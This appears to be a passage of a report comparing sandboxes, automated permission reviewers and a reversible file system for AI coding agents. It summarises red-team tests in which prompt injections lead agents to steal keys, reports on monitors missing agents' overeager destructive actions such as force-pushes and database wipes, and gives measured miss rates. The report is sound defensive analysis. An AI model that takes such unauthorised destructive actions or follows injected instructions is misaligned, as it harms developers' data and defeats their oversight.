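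When something is missing, the quickest fix is to share another folder from the laptop. After a few failures, a developer could have shared `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws` and the Docker socket, each for a good reason. The agent could then use the same logins as on the bare host, despite running on a separate kernel. A developer who shares the whole home folder with write access could lose its contents to an `rm -rf` like the one that emptied Matt Shumer's.

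A network connection can expose outside files to agents in a virtual machine, as a shared folder does. Denicola links a desktop, laptop and virtual machine with Tailscale, a private network service, and allows logins between them without repeated checks. Denicola notes that this lets agents in the virtual machine fetch files from the other machines, and that enabling remote login only on the virtual machine would prevent it. The restricted version is the better choice for developers who adopt the set-up for its isolation.

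Shared settings can also spread harm between sandboxes. Docker lets several sandboxes share a folder of agent skills, which are reusable instructions, and makes the folder read-only by default. Docker says that if the developer allows writing, changes will appear in the other sandboxes that share the folder. Fedora Magazine's example keeps Claude's login and settings in a volume with the same name for every project. This is convenient but conflicts with Anthropic's practice of giving each project its own volume.

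### How five set-ups compare

The table covers three local designs, a long-lived virtual machine and hosted services. The hosted services include Docker's cloud sandboxes, which use the same commands as its local ones, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026).

| Set-up | Start-up | Toolchain | Host state | Upkeep |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
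| Docker Sandboxes | "Fast", a vendor's claim without a figure; the environment persists | Linux, with a private Docker engine | Shares the project folder; injects keys into web requests | Each sandbox stores its own images |
| Podman with krun | Boots in hundreds of milliseconds, after the image build | Any Linux image; the developer sets memory, user IDs and file labels | Shares the project folder; Claude's login sits inside | Three files per project, or a script that creates them |
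| Prime Radiant's external sandboxes | Two commands for the simplest version; no timing | Linux, but the simplest version emulates a 32-bit processor | The agent's login and settings stay on the Mac; a proxy adds keys | Prototypes, with a separate server to run |
| Denicola's virtual machine | None per task, because it stays on | Ubuntu, which can run its own containers and virtual machines | The developer sets it up once, and it persists | A second operating system, a private network and settings to synchronise |
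| Hosted sandboxes | Under a second for most snapshot restores, by Vercel's account | Linux, with limits on memory and session length in some services | Nothing from the laptop; some services inject keys | The vendor runs the machines; the developer pays and refreshes snapshots |

Docker has the most convenient package for a typical Linux project, but its advertising exaggerates. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) says there is "no tradeoff" and that near-instant starts leave no performance reason to work on the host. Its technical documentation says the sandboxes trade "higher resource overhead" for isolation, since each one runs a virtual machine and its own Docker engine. A fast boot also does not shorten the first download and installation, as the time budget shows. Docker starts agents in skip-permission mode by default, which is reasonable inside a microVM but means nobody reviews what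 the agent does to the shared project folder.

Podman with krun gives a Linux user a similar boundary with ordinary container commands, but the developer must handle details that Docker hides. The microVM starts as the root user whatever the image specifies, and an older version had a bug that stopped the Enter key from working in coding agents. Fedora Magazine warns that a microVM is not a perfect boundary and recommends a full or cloud virtual machine for potentially dangerous software.

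Denicola's approach suits someone who uses several computers and wants work to continue with the laptop closed. Codex runs inside the virtual machine with full access and no prompts. Denicola was happy with the result after "months of tinkering", much longer than Warski's two hours. Much of Denicola's time went into remote access, because terminal sessions kept breaking and the Claude desktop app handled remote work badly, so a developer with one computer would need far less. The long start-up happens only once, but the machine holds every project's code and credentials, so one hijacked session could reach all of them.

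An agent in a hosted sandbox cannot reach the developer's laptop at all. Hosted sandboxes suit tasks that a developer can describe in a message and review as a pull request, but they are awkward for projects that depend on a company's internal network or an unpublished database. Vercel's sub-second figure covers only the restore, so a new project still has to install its packages once.

Independent comparisons of these products are only beginning to appear. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), published by Kudelski Security on 23 November, compares nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use microVMs, so the developer has to rebuild the toolchain inside them. Nono applies operating-system rules to programs on the host and leaves the existing tools in place. OpenShell combines similar rules with Docker. NVIDIA makes OpenShell, and its article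 *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* recommends it and claims that it takes two commands to set up.

Prasakis wrote 23 tests of features such as file sharing and pasting images to compare his own sandbox, SideKernel, with similar products. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes scored highest. He scored only whether each feature existed, and he acknowledges that this does not show how easy the feature is to use, which decides whether a developer keeps using the sandbox.

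In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting tried six kinds of attack on Claude Code's built-in sandbox, nono and two sandboxes of its own. According to its *AI Insight #5*, none of the four blocked everything, but each was better than no sandbox. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* recommends network settings for Docker's product but calls the product's use a trial rather than a standard.

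## Tests of automated review and reversible file changes

A developer can also avoid permission prompts while leaving the agent, its tools and its logins on the laptop. Claude Code and Codex do this with an automated reviewer. YoloFS, a research file system, holds back the agent's changes until the developer accepts them. In the published tests, Claude Code's reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts did, though both reviewers let some through. YoloFS undid damage to files but cannot recall a leaked secret or restore a remote database.

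### How auto mode sorts actions

In its account of building auto mode, Anthropic describes three tiers:

1. Actions that change nothing, such as reading and searching files, run immediately. So do commands that match the user's own narrow allow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project run immediately, because the developer can check them in version control.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

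Current versions add some exceptions, according to Anthropic's documentation. Edits to protected paths go to the reviewer even inside the project. The first time the agent's file tools try to read something outside the project, Claude Code asks the developer whether to allow such reads from then on.

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, a model instructed to err towards blocking gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action. If it decides not to block, the action runs. Otherwise, the model gets the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and it can then clear the action. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

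The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's `CLAUDE.md` file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple reads and searches. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, which could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and tool results, which can contain prompt injections. If a file in a repository instructs the agent to send `.env` to a web address and the agent tries to do so, the reviewer receives only the attempt, which the user's messages don't authorise. A separate scanner checks tool output before the agent's model reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection.

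If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, a reviewer without access to tool output cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job ID or guessed it. The reviewer also has the text of any script the agent wrote during the session, but for a script that was already in the repository, it may have only the command that runs it.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent is told why and tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the permission prompts return. The reviewer also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". But in a long session, Claude Code may condense the conversation and drop the message that set the limit, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

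### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions before release.

| Test set | What the percentage counts | First stage alone | Both stages |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

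The second stage can only clear actions that the first has flagged, so it can add misses but cannot catch those the first stage let through. In the synthetic set, 18 attempts got past the first stage and the second cleared another 39. The second stage also reduced the number of harmless calls blocked from about 850 to 40.

At a rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 100 such calls has about a one in three chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. Each wrong block normally leads to a retry. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a denial, though that figure counts both correct and wrong denials.

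The 17% miss rate is much less certain because it comes from nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% for the first stage is not a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a reviewer to catch too.

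In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the remote repository. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm.

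Anthropic calls the mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. It does not offer the mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The careful group may be small. In the test where 13.6% of paid testers refused a planted dangerous command, Anthropic gave the same 1,053 commands to auto mode, which blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused. Both the testers and auto mode allowed 110 commands. Auto mode may have done better here than on the 52 real actions because these commands were clearly dangerous by design, whereas judging the real actions often depended on what the user had meant.

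Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, looking for harm the user had not explicitly requested. Harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily, the harmful ones would make up a smaller share even if auto mode were no safer.

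### Tests from outside the company

Anthropic arranged two of the outside tests itself. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of the ones that worked. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught, so the improvement did not depend on Anthropic having seen the particular attacks.

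Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against each of three Claude models in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. Because repeated runs of one scenario are not independent attacks, it is safer to treat the sample as 72, which means up to about 4% of comparable scenarios could still work.

The result is also weak evidence of how well the reviewer works. With `bypassPermissions` on and no reviewer, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had almost nothing left to block. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks tuned against a current model might succeed more often.

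According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a more successful attack in August 2026. It worked against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four out of five attempts, depending on the variant. Five attempts are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that attacks can still work even when a test on a fixed set of scenarios records zero successes.

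Willison, writing before Rehberger's result, accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompting but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection figures. He described a third-party package whose instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before the tests, and the helper steals data. He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop this, since the agent would be following ordinary set-up instructions.

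The most critical independent test concerns overeager actions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts for server and deployment work that made the user's aim clear but left something else vague, such as which resources the request covered or how much damage a mistake could do. They compared auto mode's decisions on 253 actions that changed something with the correct decision for each. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

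The gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes largely from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately tested requests where consent was unclear, which is where Anthropic had found the reviewer weakest. Their 81% therefore doesn't represent typical coding, and it dates from April, before the changes that followed Apollo's test.

They also found that many of the risky actions never reached the reviewer, which the 17% does not reflect. The agent took these actions by editing project files, which auto mode allows without a check. Anthropic allows these edits because the developer can review them in version control. That works for source code, but a project folder can also hold configuration for live servers, where a bad edit does harm at the next deployment unless somebody reads the change first.

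### How Codex's reviewer differs

Auto-review, the Codex equivalent, has a narrower job. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent keeps working inside its usual sandbox and the reviewer decides only on requests to go beyond it, such as running a command outside the sandbox, reaching a blocked network address or editing files outside the permitted folders. Some calls to MCP servers also go to the reviewer. Under the `never` approval policy, Codex makes no requests, so the reviewer does nothing.

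The reviewer is itself a Codex agent, and it receives more information than Anthropic's reviewer. It sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their output, and it can look up missing facts with read-only commands. It could therefore check where a job number came from, which Anthropic's reviewer cannot do. But hostile text in a web page or file may reach the reviewer as well as the agent. No published test isolates the effect of this difference for Codex. When Anthropic gave its own reviewer the agent's messages and tool output, the reviewer performed worse on overeager actions.

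Codex's reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough, according to OpenAI's account of its own use. After a denial, Codex tells the agent to find a materially safer way or ask the user, and not to work around the denial to get the same result. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer still checks it and can deny it again.

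Trębacz and colleagues claim that Auto-review stops for a person roughly 200 times less often than manual approval. That fits their snapshot of 10,000 actions, in which manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times and Auto-review did so three times, a ratio of 240. The ratio depends on only three stops, so a batch with six would halve it to 120. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and says the proportions depend on the work and the sandbox settings. The low number of interruptions is also partly due to the sandbox, which had already removed the need to ask the user about the other 9,280 actions.

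Approval rates measure how little the reviewer interferes, not whether its approvals are correct. It approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of internal traffic, but Trębacz and colleagues compared its answers with approvals users had already given. If users were approving requests without reading them, the reviewer could agree with them almost perfectly and still approve requests it should reject.

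The safety tests used mostly synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of the actions prompted by injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate falls to 90.2% when injections that tried to delete or tamper with data are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the added misses were not serious and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer about them. They do not give the number of cases, so readers cannot calculate the uncertainty. In red-teaming, where people and models try to defeat a system, the reviewer also approved some commands it should not have.

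The Trajectory Labs test that Anthropic commissioned produced a worse result for Codex. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded in full-access mode and 5.83% in Auto-review mode. Auto-review therefore prevented about 70% of the successful attacks, well short of 99.3%. All the agents used a browser through an MCP server, and Codex's sandbox does not cover such tools. Some of the attacks may never have triggered a review. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, and it notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review that could change the result.

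### What a missed action costs

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so auto mode usually runs without one unless the developer changes the setting. Auto-review assumes a sandbox, so the same mistake by a reviewer can have different consequences in the two systems.

In auto mode on the bare host, only the reviewer can stop a clean-up command that would delete `~/Documents`. In Codex, the same command starts inside the sandbox, and the operating system refuses the deletion. The folder is lost only if the agent then asks to rerun the command outside the sandbox and the reviewer agrees.

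The sandbox does less to prevent damage inside the project, because the agent may write there without Codex consulting the reviewer. Auto mode does send shell commands that change project files to its reviewer. By default, it blocks `git reset --hard` when that would discard uncommitted work, and any command that irreversibly destroys files older than the session. It also blocks a forced deletion of a folder named only by a variable if the reviewer cannot tell what the variable contains. That rule addresses the kind of variable error behind several of the lost home folders.

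To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an agent issues 20 destructive shell commands, ten aimed at project files and ten at files elsewhere, and each reviewer misses one in ten.

| Set-up | Project files: commands that succeed | Files elsewhere: commands that succeed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Auto mode, no sandbox | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Codex sandbox with Auto-review | 10 of 10 | At most 1 of 10 |

The second row assumes the worst case, in which the agent asks to rerun every refused command. If the agent gave up after each refusal instead, the last figure would be zero. Committed work would survive the ten project commands because the sandbox protects `.git`.

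The example leaves out theft, where the sandbox matters more. Under Codex's network block, a command that reads an SSH key needs approval before it can send the key out. In Claude Code's auto mode without a sandbox, the network is open, so one approved command can read the key and send it. Enabling Claude Code's sandbox adds a similar second barrier, and Anthropic says the sandbox and auto mode can be combined, with some exceptions.

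### A file system that holds changes back

A reviewer has to predict what a command will do from its text. YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built in response to their study of 290 reports, lets the command run and shows what it did. It works as a layer between the agent's commands and the whole disk. Suppose a developer asks the agent to format the code, and the project's formatting script also deletes two documentation files:

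1. The agent runs the script. YoloFS saves the changed files in a separate store and records the deletions in a journal, leaving the real files untouched. Later commands from the agent get the changed version of the disk.
2. When the script finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the script created, changed or deleted.
3. The agent can return to the snapshot from before the script ran. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can also go forward again if returning was the mistake.
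4. At the end of the session, the developer reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real disk or discards them. The agent has no way to commit its own changes.

Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS checks some accesses before they happen. If the developer has not yet decided about a path, YoloFS pauses the command and prompts them. When a malicious Rust package tries to read an SSH key during `cargo build`, the prompt is about `~/.ssh/id_rsa` rather than the harmless-looking build. The answer can become a permanent rule for that path that applies to every program. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses the access.

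Holding back file changes slows disk access only slightly. Reads and writes of a large file ran within about 2% of normal speed. In a test based on real changes to the Linux kernel, the only added delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files at the end.

### What the evaluation found

Zhong and colleagues set up 11 small projects in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, a build-cleaning script also deleted the README, and a code checker deleted source files. In some projects the agent could read the harmful script, but in three it had only a compiled program. The researchers compared four agents working normally with Claude Code working through YoloFS.

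Without YoloFS, Claude Code caused the damage in ten of the 11 tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it. GitHub's Copilot also caused damage in ten, while Gemini CLI did so in nine and could not run the command in the other two. Codex's sandbox stopped the command every time, and Codex then asked to run it outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues did not count that as a success because the request named only the command and did not indicate the damage.

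With YoloFS, the real files remained intact in all 11 tasks. In eight of them, Claude noticed and reverted unexpected changes without being told to look for them. After a packaging command deleted the source folder and the licence, Claude immediately undid the deletion, then traced it through three layers of scripts.

In the other three, Claude accepted the damage because it looked like part of the task. One deployment script copied the source folder to a new location and then deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deploying. YoloFS still held the change back, so a user could have rejected it.

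No people took part, so whether users would reject such changes is untested. The projects were kept to 10 to 41 lines of code so that odd changes would be easier to spot. After a real session that installs packages and edits dozens of files, the final list of changes could be thousands of lines long, and a developer might accept it unread, as many do with permission prompts. The share of tasks that the agent would correct on its own is also uncertain because there were only 11 tasks, which gives a 95% interval of about 43% to 90%.

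A second test counted interruptions across 112 simple file tasks. Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced user decisions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex, which uses an ordinary in-place sandbox, succeeded every time and also needed 0.4 decisions, so YoloFS interrupted users no less than that sandbox did. YoloFS differed in what it asked about and in letting users undo the result. The comparison with Claude Code alone is out of date because the test used a version that asked before most commands.

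Some agents offer a limited undo. An earlier draft by Zhong and colleagues compared six agents in early 2026. Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot could reverse changes made with their own file-editing tools, but not those made by shell commands. OpenCode and Gemini CLI kept a hidden Git copy, and Codex had no rollback. Shell commands caused 65% of the damage in the 290 reports, so an undo feature that doesn't cover them can't reverse most of it.

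### What undo cannot reach

YoloFS can reverse only changes to files. An email, a `git push` or a request to a cloud service takes effect immediately, and discarding the session does not undo it. YoloFS could have protected the home folders that GPT-5.6 deleted, because those deletions would have stayed in the journal. It would not have saved Bruno Lemos's production database, which the agent's tests cleared over a connection. It also would not protect a database on the laptop that the developer started outside YoloFS, because the database program writes directly to the real disk.

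To prevent leaks, YoloFS relies on a permission prompt before a program reads a file. If the developer allows a program to read a configuration file that contains a key, YoloFS does not control where the key goes afterward. Access to the project folder needs no permission by default, so an `.env` file inside it would need its own rule.

Zhong and colleagues suggest extending the same approach to databases and web services by showing an agent's effects there, making them reversible, and asking before any that cannot be reversed. Until then, those effects need another control, such as limited credentials, a network block or a reviewer. An automated reviewer is fairly well suited to this, since auto mode's block list includes production migrations, force-pushes and sending sensitive data out, none of which YoloFS can reverse. YoloFS catches a script whose damage is not apparent from the command,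 which is hard for a reviewer that receives little more than the command. Zhong and colleagues did not test the two together.

Developers who want to try the combination need Linux, because YoloFS runs inside the Linux kernel. It supports versions 6.8 and 7.0, the defaults in Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04. On a Mac, they have to run the agent in a Linux virtual machine, which lacks the tools and logins already set up on the Mac.
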